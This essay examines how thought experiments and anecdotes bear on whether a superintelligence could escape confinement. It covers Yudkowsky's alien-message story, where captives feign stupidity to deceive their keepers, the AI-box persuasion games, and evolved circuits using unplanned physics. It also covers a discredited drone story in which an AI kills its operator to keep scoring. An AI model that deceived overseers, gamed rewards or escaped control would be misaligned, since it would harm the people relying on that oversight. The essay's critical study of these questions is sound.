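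Philosophers disagree about how anyone can learn about falling objects just by thinking. John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, so any knowledge of the world it yields must come from its premises, some of which the reader may hold without having noticed. He has not found a scientific thought experiment that he can't rebuild as an argument.

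Norton imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows electricity left over. The picture is clear, but the machine would violate conservation of energy. Picturing something in detail is therefore no evidence that it would work, and the same applies to a detailed picture of an AI escaping from confinement.

Norton's main argument starts from the fact that people can use thought experiments reliably, even though some are misleading. Something must distinguish the good ones, and readers must be able to find it in the text, since they can judge a thought experiment without knowing who wrote it. Details such as whether an imagined bucket is wood or leather don't change the result, so the distinguishing feature must be a form that can be reused with different contents. This is roughly what logicians mean by a form of argument, though Norton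 accepts informal and inductive arguments as well as strict proofs.

Brown thinks a few thought experiments do more than this. He notes that nobody collected new data between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's. But Galileo's result isn't a truth of logic either, because bodies might have fallen according to their colour. If red things fell faster than blue ones, tying two red balls together wouldn't make a redder ball, and no contradiction would follow. Brown concludes that the thinker perceives a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye, much as he believes mathematicians perceive mathematical objects. He admits that this perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can, and that the burden of proof is on him.

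The colour example seems to help Norton more than Brown. It shows that Galileo's argument depends on weights adding up when bodies are joined, which people know from lifting things. Norton also objects that we know when to distrust our eyes, such as in poor light, but not when to distrust our perception of laws. If a believer just sees that a superior mind would find a way out, and a doubter just sees that it wouldn't, neither can give the other a reason to change their mind.

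Brown has a better reply to the claim that thought experiments are just arguments. Suppose that whenever we judge one person to be bigger than another, the bigger one has more molecules. It wouldn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules. Similarly, people may reach a conclusion without using the argument that would have led them to it. That is a fair point about psychology, but someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion still needs to know whether the argument is good.

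The historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler emphasise concepts instead. Kuhn thought scientists could learn about their own ways of thinking from a thought experiment. For example, he thought some of Galileo's cases forced Aristotelians to separate average speed from speed at an instant, which they had treated as one concept. Gendler argues that readers can't work out which belief to drop from the contradiction about the tied balls alone. A reader has to ask what she would expect if she met such a case, and her answer reorganises how she thinks about weight and speed.

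Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, agrees that a contradiction leaves this choice open, but he doubts that the reader's expectation deserves trust unless an argument supports it. He adds that arguments can reorganise concepts too. Mathematicians assumed that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. This short argument was enough to make mathematicians change their concept of a set.

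Kuhn and Gendler do describe something that happens in arguments about the box. Many people think of a secure computer as one whose known exits are all blocked. After hearing about the air conditioner, they may begin to distinguish such a computer from one with no exits. They have learned no new fact about computers, but they may notice that their evidence covered only known exits.

### Opposite results

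Norton tests these accounts on pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor, which generates lift by pushing air down. If the rotor pushes down a mass m of air each second at speed v, its lift is m × v.

If we double the rotor's radius and halve its rate of rotation, with the blades shaped so that the air also moves at half its former speed, the rotor sweeps four times the area and moves 4 × ½ = 2 times as much air each second. Lift is the mass of air moved each second times the air's speed, so it stays the same. After ten steps, the rotor is 1,024 times as wide, turns at 1/1,024 of its original rate, and still produces the original lift. If the steps go on forever, the result is an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn and still holds up the helicopter.

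An ordinary rotor that isn't turning produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that. If the doubling goes on forever, the result is again an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn, but this one produces no lift.

The mistake is in the version with the slowing rotor. Some air is moving at every step, however slowly, but none is moving at the limit, and there can be no lift without moving air. Norton can explain the failure by identifying a false premise, that what holds at every step must also hold at the limit. The failure is harder to explain if thought experiments work by direct insight.

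Arguments about superintelligence can go wrong in the same way. A believer may reason that every increase in intelligence so far has brought new powers, so an unlimited intelligence would have unlimited powers. A doubter may reason that making a simple program slightly cleverer doesn't open the sealed box that holds it, so no amount of cleverness ever will. Each extends a pattern to an extreme without showing that it still holds there.

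An opposing case can weaken a thought experiment without being very plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a defence lawyer's alternative account, which only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Believers and doubters can therefore weaken each other's thought experiments much more easily than they can establish anything with their own.

### The slow aliens

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is one of the best-known thought experiments about superintelligence. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, and their changes are one second apart only when seen from Earth.

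People treat the changes as a string of bits. They find that it divides into groups of 32, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. The stars stop flickering after about a month and a half and some 4.2 million bits. After years of work, two main theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a kind of computation. A second grid arrives ten years after the first and supports the picture theory. A third gives information about acceleration and forces a major revision. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

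Thousands of years later, humans learn that the senders are tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that they live in a simulation run by beings who are powerful, slow and not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid while they study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and get someone outside to mix vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better ones. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

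The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky is replying to people who say there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can learn from finite data. He agrees, because each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But thirty ideal bits would be enough to identify one possibility among a billion equally likely ones, and a few frames of video contain millions of bits. He thinks people wrongly assume that a limit must be close to what they are used to, and gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but far greater than a flame-retardant suit can withstand.

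He then makes a more specific claim. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. The argument can be rebuilt like this:

1. A few frames of video contain far more information than it takes to single out one simple set of physical laws.
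2. Good mathematicians can think of the necessary mathematics before anyone has a use for it, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later used.
3. A civilisation full of Einsteins, with ten years to study each frame, would therefore be considering general relativity by the third frame.
4. A superintelligence would use the frames at least as well as that civilisation.
5. So a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

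The story is meant to make the third step believable. But Yudkowsky decided that the grids would be informative and that the physicists would guess correctly, just as Norton decided that his brass meter would show a surplus. Another author could decide differently. The story reminded one reader of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which humanity also tries to decode a message from the stars, but with a completely different outcome. Nothing in either story shows which outcome is more realistic.

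Other readers objected that the humans in the story start with a world of their own, thousands of years of science and a large stock of mathematics, while a machine that knew only three frames of video would have none of this. The humans also haven't fully worked out the aliens' physics from the grids, even millennia after the first grid. They make their last advances by reading the aliens' physics papers, and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. So even in the story, the escape depends on experiments that somebody carried out.

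To fit half a billion years into three days, the story also assumes thought about 60 billion times as fast as the captors'. Yudkowsky and Soares's own estimate for a machine is a factor of 10,000, which would make three days feel like 82 years. A believer can answer that many copies of the machine could work at once, or that 82 years is plenty. But a reader who was convinced by the half a billion years hasn't yet been given a reason to expect an escape in 82 years.

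### What three frames show

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a rebuttal of the claim about the apple. He took it to mean that a superintelligence with no other information would give Newton's theory of gravity a high probability after three frames, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

He accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot. A single image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly in the second frame, markings near its centre have moved further than those near its edge, and some have disappeared on one side while new ones have appeared on the other. A clever observer could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that it is speeding up. But later frames mostly repeat what the observer already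 knows, so the twenty-first adds very little. More bits don't help if they are about the wrong thing, just as a 400-megapixel camera records nothing about a scene while its lens cap is on.

According to Newton, any two masses attract each other. But in a video of two apples falling side by side, the apples fall at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other. To someone who had never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against Newton.

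titotal works out how weak the attraction is for two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. He gives an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹², which is too small by a factor of about ten, so some of his other figures are also wrong.

| Two 0.1 kg apples, half a metre apart, with no other forces | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
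|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple, in m/s² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The corrected figures do not change his conclusion. No webcam can detect a movement of 1.3 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Three frames of ordinary video, at 30 frames a second, also span only a fifteenth of a second rather than ten seconds. In that time an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres, while the other apple's gravity moves it sideways by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is about seven billion times as strong as the attraction between the apples.

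Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help either. Two apples side by side change the airflow around them, which could draw them together slightly. An observer who had never heard of wind couldn't separate this effect from gravity.

Physicists solve such problems by isolating variables, which means arranging things so that only the effect they are looking for can change the result. Someone filming an apple wouldn't do this by accident. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 18th century, he used one that weighed about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind.

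The frames show that things accelerate downwards, but not why. titotal lists several explanations besides the attraction between masses. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could speed up by themselves unless something stops them. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, the observer has to suppose an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

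General relativity is even harder to infer. The evidence that persuaded physicists included an error of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Newton's prediction for Mercury's orbit, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree. For an apple falling near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion.

titotal ends with a trick. He had invited readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass and work out how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both pictures came from computer graphics, and the software that produced them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently inferred either theory from them would have been right about our universe only by luck.

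### Considering a theory and having reason to believe it

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he claimed only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity after three frames, not that it would believe the theory. People usually compare three or four theories at a time, while a superintelligence might consider millions. On this reading the claim is much easier to accept, and most of titotal's calculations don't count against it.

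titotal had seen this reading and rejected it. He thinks that phrases like "dominant hypothesis" imply a deduction from the video, and points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations. What matters, he says, is whether the machine could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything.

Bayes' rule shows how much the two readings differ. Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same three frames, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the machine's prior odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton, they would still be 1,000 to 1 after it saw the frames. Whether it takes general relativity seriously therefore depends entirely on its prior.

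Some commenters on a forum copy of the rebuttal therefore argued about the prior. One suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry. titotal answered that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The commenter replied that titotal was confusing the law that is easiest to compute with the one that is simplest to state.

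titotal then conceded that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about physics. The commenter agreed that it is a more natural idea for someone who already has good evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, and declined to defend the claim about three frames. They ended up much closer together than they had started, after separating a question about simplicity from a question about video.

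Another commenter argued that a world with only Newton's laws couldn't contain apples, because apples need chemistry and chemistry needs quantum mechanics, so a superintelligence might work out which laws allow apples to exist. titotal replied that his own apple had needed only a graphics program, not chemistry. The commenter had already granted that a machine that might be in a simulation could draw only limited conclusions, but thought it could still reason about what would follow if the picture were real.

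Another comment raised a difficulty for both sides. To explain a picture, a theory has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and describing those objects takes far more information than describing the laws. A machine looking for the shortest complete explanation might therefore accept the wrong laws if they made the objects' descriptions shorter.

One of titotal's rival explanations, an accelerating spaceship, helps the defenders' case. Einstein imagined someone in a sealed lift who can't tell whether gravity is pulling on him or the lift is accelerating through empty space, and this became one of the starting points of general relativity. A machine that seriously considered the spaceship explanation would have started from the same idea. But Einstein already had special relativity, and the experiments behind it, when he developed the idea further.

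The claim seems wrong as titotal reads it and plausible as its defenders read it, but the plausible version seems to give little support to the idea that a machine could escape through unknown physics. To use an unknown effect, the machine would have to know which of its hypotheses was true with enough confidence to act on it. titotal also admits that no real system would be as limited as the one he discusses. A machine trained on the internet would start with the results of centuries of experiments, so his rebuttal doesn't show what it could work out from them.

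### When an imagined case should count

Galileo's argument worked because his opponents already accepted its premises. The philosopher James McAllister, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks thought experiments in general count as evidence only where people accept the premises that make them relevant. If he is right, whether a thought experiment gives the doubter in the argument about the box a reason to change their mind depends on what the doubter already believes.

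*That Alien Message* can be turned into an argument like Galileo's if it is applied to a different claim from the one about the apple. Suppose a doubter thinks there is only a 1% chance that a boxed superintelligence could learn enough to fool its keepers. But she is 90% confident that brilliant humans with ages to think could fool slow and careless captors, and 90% confident that, if they could, a superintelligence could do the same to us. She should then think the chance that the superintelligence could fool its keepers is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

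The doubter's credences are inconsistent, so she has a reason to change at least one of them even though she has learned nothing new about machines. But she doesn't have to raise her 1% to 81%. She may decide that she was far too confident about the step from the humans to the superintelligence, since the humans had half a billion years and the machine won't have that long. To keep her 1%, she would have to lower her confidence in that step from 90% to about 1%, which she may find hard to defend.

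Thought experiments work best against claims that contain words like "never" or "always", because one coherent case is enough to refute them. They can even give someone who assigns a possibility zero probability a reason to reconsider, by showing that zero conflicts with something else the person believes. But they can't establish whether the new probability should be 0.1% or 50%. Doubters can use the same method against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent can always find a way to win. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, at least if the agent has to follow the rules.

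A thought experiment gives people no reason to change their minds when the point they dispute is one of its premises. If someone imagines a machine that discovers an unknown force and uses it to send a message through a wall, a doubter can agree that the message would get out and still doubt that such a force exists.

A thought experiment can also fail because its description leaves too much out. Bokulich and Frappier, in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, discuss a case that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr argued about in 1930. A clock opens a shutter in a box and releases a single particle of light at a known moment. Weighing the box before and after gives the particle's energy. This seemed to break the limit that quantum mechanics sets on how precisely anyone can know both the energy and the time. Bohr replied that the box moves slightly during the weighing, and that by general relativity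 a clock's rate depends on its height in a gravitational field. The time therefore becomes uncertain enough to preserve the limit.

Norton thinks Einstein and Bohr used different premises about space and time, which the description of the box had left open. They may not even have been discussing the same question, since a colleague told Bohr in a 1931 letter that Einstein no longer doubted the rule and had invented the box for a different purpose. Bokulich and Frappier suggest that thought experiments may be useful to scientists partly because they leave some details open, which lets people rework them. But two people who fill in those details differently can reach opposite results without either making a mistake.

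"A superintelligence in a sealed room" leaves open far more than Einstein's box did, including what the machine has read, whether it has a camera, how long it runs and who talks to it. A believer may imagine a machine with the whole internet in its memory and years to think, while a doubter imagines one with a keyboard and a suspicious guard. They should settle these details before they compare how confident they are.

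The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* vary in how well they meet these conditions. In one, gods compete by sponsoring different kinds of living things, and the others are unimpressed by the god of the early humans, whose creatures have no claws or armour. Readers already know that humans became the dominant species. The parable is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks a mind without physical strength could never become powerful, though it doesn't show how much further a greater intelligence could go.

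Another parable describes birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. It helps readers see that an intelligent species could care about something that seems pointless to us. But it offers no evidence that training would give an AI goals this strange. Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the book uses parables where it needs evidence is fair on this point, although a parable can still refute the claim that all intelligent beings must share our values.

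The book's longer story about an AI that invents microscopic self-replicating factories is weaker as an argument about capabilities, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the factories are possible and that the AI finds out how to build them. Doubters dispute both. The story does make clear what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and a doubter could use it to ask them which step they think is most likely to fail.

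## What can an anecdote prove?

The best-known anecdotes about confining a superintelligence come from the AI-box game, in which one person plays the AI and another, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it.

Yudkowsky proposed the game in 2002 to people who said they could always refuse. They could resolve beforehand, as firmly as they liked, to keep the AI in, but they had to talk to him in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If he failed to persuade them to let him out, he would pay them $10. Nathan Russell played in March and let him out. David McFadzean played in July, for $20. Yudkowsky recalls in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that McFadzean knew about the first result, said it wasn't a proof, and still couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind. McFadzean let him out too, after a game that Yudkowsky told the mailing list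 had lasted about four hours.

The players in these two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length. Yudkowsky then published a full set of rules. The AI player may say anything, true or false, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. Obtaining something a real AI could use to escape, such as a limited internet connection, doesn't count either. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can otherwise resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. There is only one gatekeeper, who can't consult friends or a committee and who settles any dispute about the rules. Afterwards the players announce only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

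People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could win. He had previously played only against people who wanted to contain a superhuman AI in a box and couldn't imagine being persuaded to let it out. The new challengers seemed just curious, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped playing because he disliked what losing did to him.

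On the page of rules, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

### What a single loss refutes

When a sceptic on the mailing list asked what such a game could prove, Yudkowsky answered more confidently that it was meant to refute the people who kept telling him they could imagine nothing that would convince them against their will. His answer is compatible with calling the evidence anecdotal, because one real counterexample, however unusual, refutes a universal claim.

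McFadzean was nevertheless right that Russell's loss proved nothing about McFadzean himself. He claimed that nobody could persuade him, and another person's defeat doesn't contradict that. But the defeat does weaken his reason for the claim, which was that he couldn't imagine a winning argument, because Russell hadn't been able to imagine one either before he lost to one.

| Claim | What one genuine loss by a gatekeeper does to it |
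|---|---|
| No determined person could be persuaded | Refutes it |
| I could not be persuaded | Doesn't contradict it, but weakens "I can't imagine how" as a reason for believing it |
| Gatekeepers hardly ever lose | Counts against it, by an amount that depends on how many games people have played |
| A superintelligence could persuade most real guards | Supports it only if the game is enough like the real situation |

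All of this assumes that the gatekeeper was determined. The cryptographer Hal Finney (2002) was impressed by the first two results, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky said he would propose this next time.

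### How often gatekeepers lose

If you thought before the five games that every win rate for Yudkowsky from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then after three wins and two losses, Laplace's rule gives him a 4/7 chance, or 57%, of winning the next game. But the range that has a 95% chance of containing his true win rate is wide, from about 22% to 88%, so he could be a player who usually fails or one who nearly always succeeds.

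Five games are enough to make a very low loss rate implausible. If gatekeepers like these lost only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more losses in five games would be about 1 in 100,000. But the gatekeepers were volunteers, and nobody knows how they compare with the people who would guard a real machine.

*AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, claims that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. The stakes could also explain his record, since he won both games with trivial stakes but only one of the three with large ones. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. He may be right, but if Yudkowsky's two losses were randomly distributed among the five games, there would be a 30% chance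 of both being in high-stakes games.

Others have played since, including a forum user called Tuxedage. He lost his first game as the AI and won his second, which he describes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. (The other win in the title was as a gatekeeper.) He then played two people who each paid $300 to try to resist him, and everyone wrote down forecasts.

| | Alexei | Anonymous gatekeeper |
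|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper's forecast that Tuxedage would win | 2% | under 1% |
| Tuxedage's forecast that he would win | 90% | 85% |
| Result | Gatekeeper won | Gatekeeper won |
| Gatekeeper's later estimate that Tuxedage would beat an average person | 80% | 90% |

Tuxedage's forecasts implied a 1.5% chance that he would lose both games, while the gatekeepers' forecasts implied a chance of about 97%. His two losses therefore favoured the gatekeepers' forecasts by about 65 to 1, although he made his 90% forecast before accepting a rule change that helped Alexei. Yet both gatekeepers were much more impressed by him after the games than before.

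Each felt he had come close to giving in, which is evidence that a bare result leaves out. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate your chance of being persuaded. Tuxedage was less sure, and wondered whether his opponents were impressed only because they had paid to play. He also pointed out that, unlike Yudkowsky's first opponents, they already believed a real AI might beat them. He later gave his record as three wins and three losses, but this seems to include his game as a gatekeeper, so he had probably won two and lost three as the AI.

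Adding up the published games wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because people are more likely to write about a surprising result. After his first win as the AI, Tuxedage said that he knew of many games but of hardly any other AI player who had won. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the forum user Datawitch describes giving in after about four hours, despite having thought it impossible to lose. One reader, who had won as gatekeeper, commented that gatekeepers who win as expected may not bother to report it. Another mentioned easily winning a game against a friend years earlier.

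Suppose people play 200 games and the AI wins 10 of them, or 5%. If someone writes up all 10 AI wins but only 19 of the 190 gatekeeper wins, the AI will have won 10 of the 29 reported games, or 34%.

Bets could provide better evidence. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that he would not be persuaded, with both stakes negotiable up to ten times those amounts. Anyone who thought they had more than a one-in-eleven chance of persuading him should have accepted, but he predicted that nobody would. Other readers also offered to bet on themselves as gatekeepers, and one declined to play the AI because they expected to lose.

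### The argument over secrecy

Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations because he didn't want people to read them and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. He thought that people who didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to rule out the same thing happening to them. His worry is reasonable, because a transcript contains only what one player said to one gatekeeper, and the player might have said something different to someone else.

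But secrecy leaves the public with little more than the players' word. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a scientist asked why anyone should believe that the games weren't made up. Another participant, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but agreed that somebody should run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it.

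Fakery is probably the smaller problem. Other people read the logs of several of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. The bigger problem is that the public doesn't know why the gatekeepers gave in. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might release the AI to make people take the danger seriously, or might give in too easily for some reason that wouldn't apply to a real guard. Even honest players might not report this because they didn't think it mattered.

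As a compromise, someone in the same discussion suggested that a trusted third party read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe. Datawitch, who would not have said some of the things in the log if other people were going to read it, preferred to keep everything private. That is a good reason not to publish the log, but it doesn't give outsiders any more evidence.

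Because of the secrecy, the game also repeats the argument it was supposed to settle. Believers ask doubters to accept that a way out of the box exists without seeing it, and the same request irritated doubters when the argument was about strong uncontainability.

### From a persuasive person to a superintelligence

The natural argument from the game is that if a clever person can sometimes talk his way out in an evening, a superintelligence could do so more reliably. Finney accepted this argument even though he doubted the gatekeepers' commitment. On this view, Yudkowsky's losses matter less than his wins, because a superintelligence could succeed where he failed.

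The argument works only if the game resembles the real situation. A critic of Datawitch's post pointed out that the gatekeeper knew no dangerous machine would get out. Datawitch answered that the game is also harder for the AI player in several ways. A real guard might have to resist for months instead of hours, and a real AI would be far more intelligent and could try to escape without permission.

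Both are right, and nobody knows which differences matter more. Real stakes could also weaken a guard's resolve as well as strengthen it, because a real AI might be able to provide the cure for cancer that an AI player can only pretend to have.

Bayes' rule shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a skilled human would have a 60% chance of winning at least one of five games if a superintelligence could persuade most determined guards, and a 20% chance if it couldn't, because some gatekeepers give in out of curiosity or boredom. A win is then three times as likely if the claim about superintelligence is true, so a doubter who began at 10% should move to 25%. But a doubter who thinks the chance of a win is 60% even if the claim is false shouldn't move at all. The secret transcripts might have helped to settle which doubter is right. So might direct measurements of how persuasive AI systems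 are, which didn't exist when Yudkowsky played.

The game also tests one person who has sole authority to open the box. On the role-playing forum, one participant passed on a colleague's objection that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. A prison has several layers of guards, rules about who may decide what, and penalties for staff who break the rules. Byzantine Laser suspected that gatekeepers would lose much less often if the AI had to persuade several at once, especially three or more. Yudkowsky had listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying, but didn't have time to play it himself.

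So the game is poor evidence that confinement is useless. The gatekeeper who lost the third game still supported confinement because it takes few resources and might help, and thought the game provided only "a bit of evidence".

### Circuits that used what nobody had planned

The most useful anecdotes about escape through physics come from engineers who let a computer evolve their circuits. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes an experiment on a chip whose wiring could be changed by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one using only 100 of the chip's logic cells. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock or external components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods were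 about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored how differently the circuit responded to the two frequencies. It then bred the next 50 strings mostly from the better ones, with a few random changes. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant voltage regardless of the tone. By about generation 4,100, after two or three weeks, a circuit distinguished the two tones perfectly.

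Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that only about half the cells were on such a path. Next he fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Some cells mattered even though no path connected them to the output. He thought they probably influenced their immediate neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

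Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. Some of their circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, in effect acting as radio receivers.

These are single cases, but the experimenters published descriptions of their equipment and measurements of what the circuits did, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. The cases refute the claim that a circuit can interact with its surroundings only in the ways its designer intended. They aren't evidence of unknown physics, because radio waves and electromagnetic coupling were already well known.

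Believers can reasonably add that the search was blind, and that a mind that understood electronics might do better. But Thompson's computer tried about 250,000 configurations on a real chip and got a score for each. A sealed machine may be unable to detect whether its signals reach anything outside the box, and then it would have no score to improve. Also, Bird and Layzell's circuits only received signals, and sending a useful one to somebody who wasn't listening for it would be harder.

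The cases also don't show how often this sort of thing happens. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar stories from people who work with evolving programs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They checked the facts, and they wanted first-hand accounts because such stories had mostly spread among researchers by word of mouth.

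The collection is good evidence that many kinds of surprise occur. Lehman and colleagues also write that it shows how common they are, but it is poor evidence of that, because they asked for surprises and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. They also point out that researchers often treat a surprise as a bug, fix it and never mention it, so the true number could be much larger than the published one.

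Surprise also depends on what the experimenter expected. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers who know the explanation tend to overestimate how easily they would have predicted the result. A doubter who finds Thompson's circuit obvious in retrospect should remember how many people thought it was impossible.

### Two stories that may not have happened

In a popular story about neural networks, an army trains one to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well on the researchers' photographs but fails on new ones. Eventually somebody notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

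The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and couldn't establish a source for it. The versions differ in details such as which photographs were sunny. Perhaps the best lead came from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remembered hearing a talk about such a network decades earlier and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If that is the origin, other people later retold his suggestion as something that had been found to be true.

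The lesson of the tank story is still true. Networks do learn irrelevant features of their training data, and researchers have documented this in medical imaging and other fields. Anyone making this point should therefore use a documented case. The tank story adds no further evidence, because people would probably have kept repeating it whether or not it happened.

The second story was discredited within only a few days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator told it to spare one, it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around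 the world reported that this had happened in a simulation.

The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

As a thought experiment, the drone story fairly illustrates how a badly chosen reward might go wrong. It depends on assumptions about how the drone's trainers would reward it and what it would be able to do, and a doubter can question each one. If the simulation had taken place, its result would have been evidence about those assumptions. The mistaken reports presented one officer's expectations as data.

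### What to ask about a story

Assessing an anecdote starts with finding out who saw it happen and whether they left a record that someone else could check. Thompson left measurements, but the AI-box players reported only a result, which others have to take on trust. Nobody has found a first-hand account of the tank experiment.

It also helps to know how the story reached you. If people repeated it only because it was surprising, you can't tell how often such things happen without knowing how many unsurprising cases they ignored. This matters much less if you only want to know whether something is possible.

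Finally, it matters which claim the story is evidence for. A gatekeeper's loss is evidence about whether someone determined to refuse can still give in, and an evolved radio is evidence about whether circuits can use effects that nobody planned. Neither is evidence about whether undiscovered physics could be used to escape a sealed box.

A commenter on Tuxedage's post remembered reading about another AI-box player, whose gatekeepers probably came from outside Yudkowsky's circle. He recalled that all of them let the AI out except one, a religious woman. If true, the story would answer the complaint that only Yudkowsky's followers lose. But the commenter was relying on what he called an "extremely fallible memory", and allowed that the player might have invented the games. Another commenter then found a 2002 mailing-list message that seemed to be the source. Anyone who wants to use the story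 should start with that message, and would still need to learn how the player chose his gatekeepers and whether he left out any games.

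## Why do vivid stories change how likely something seems?

Psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely, even when they know they are only imagining it. A thought experiment like the colonel's drone story can therefore make an outcome seem more likely without providing any new data.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist J. S. Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Students who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but they didn't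 predict a better season record.

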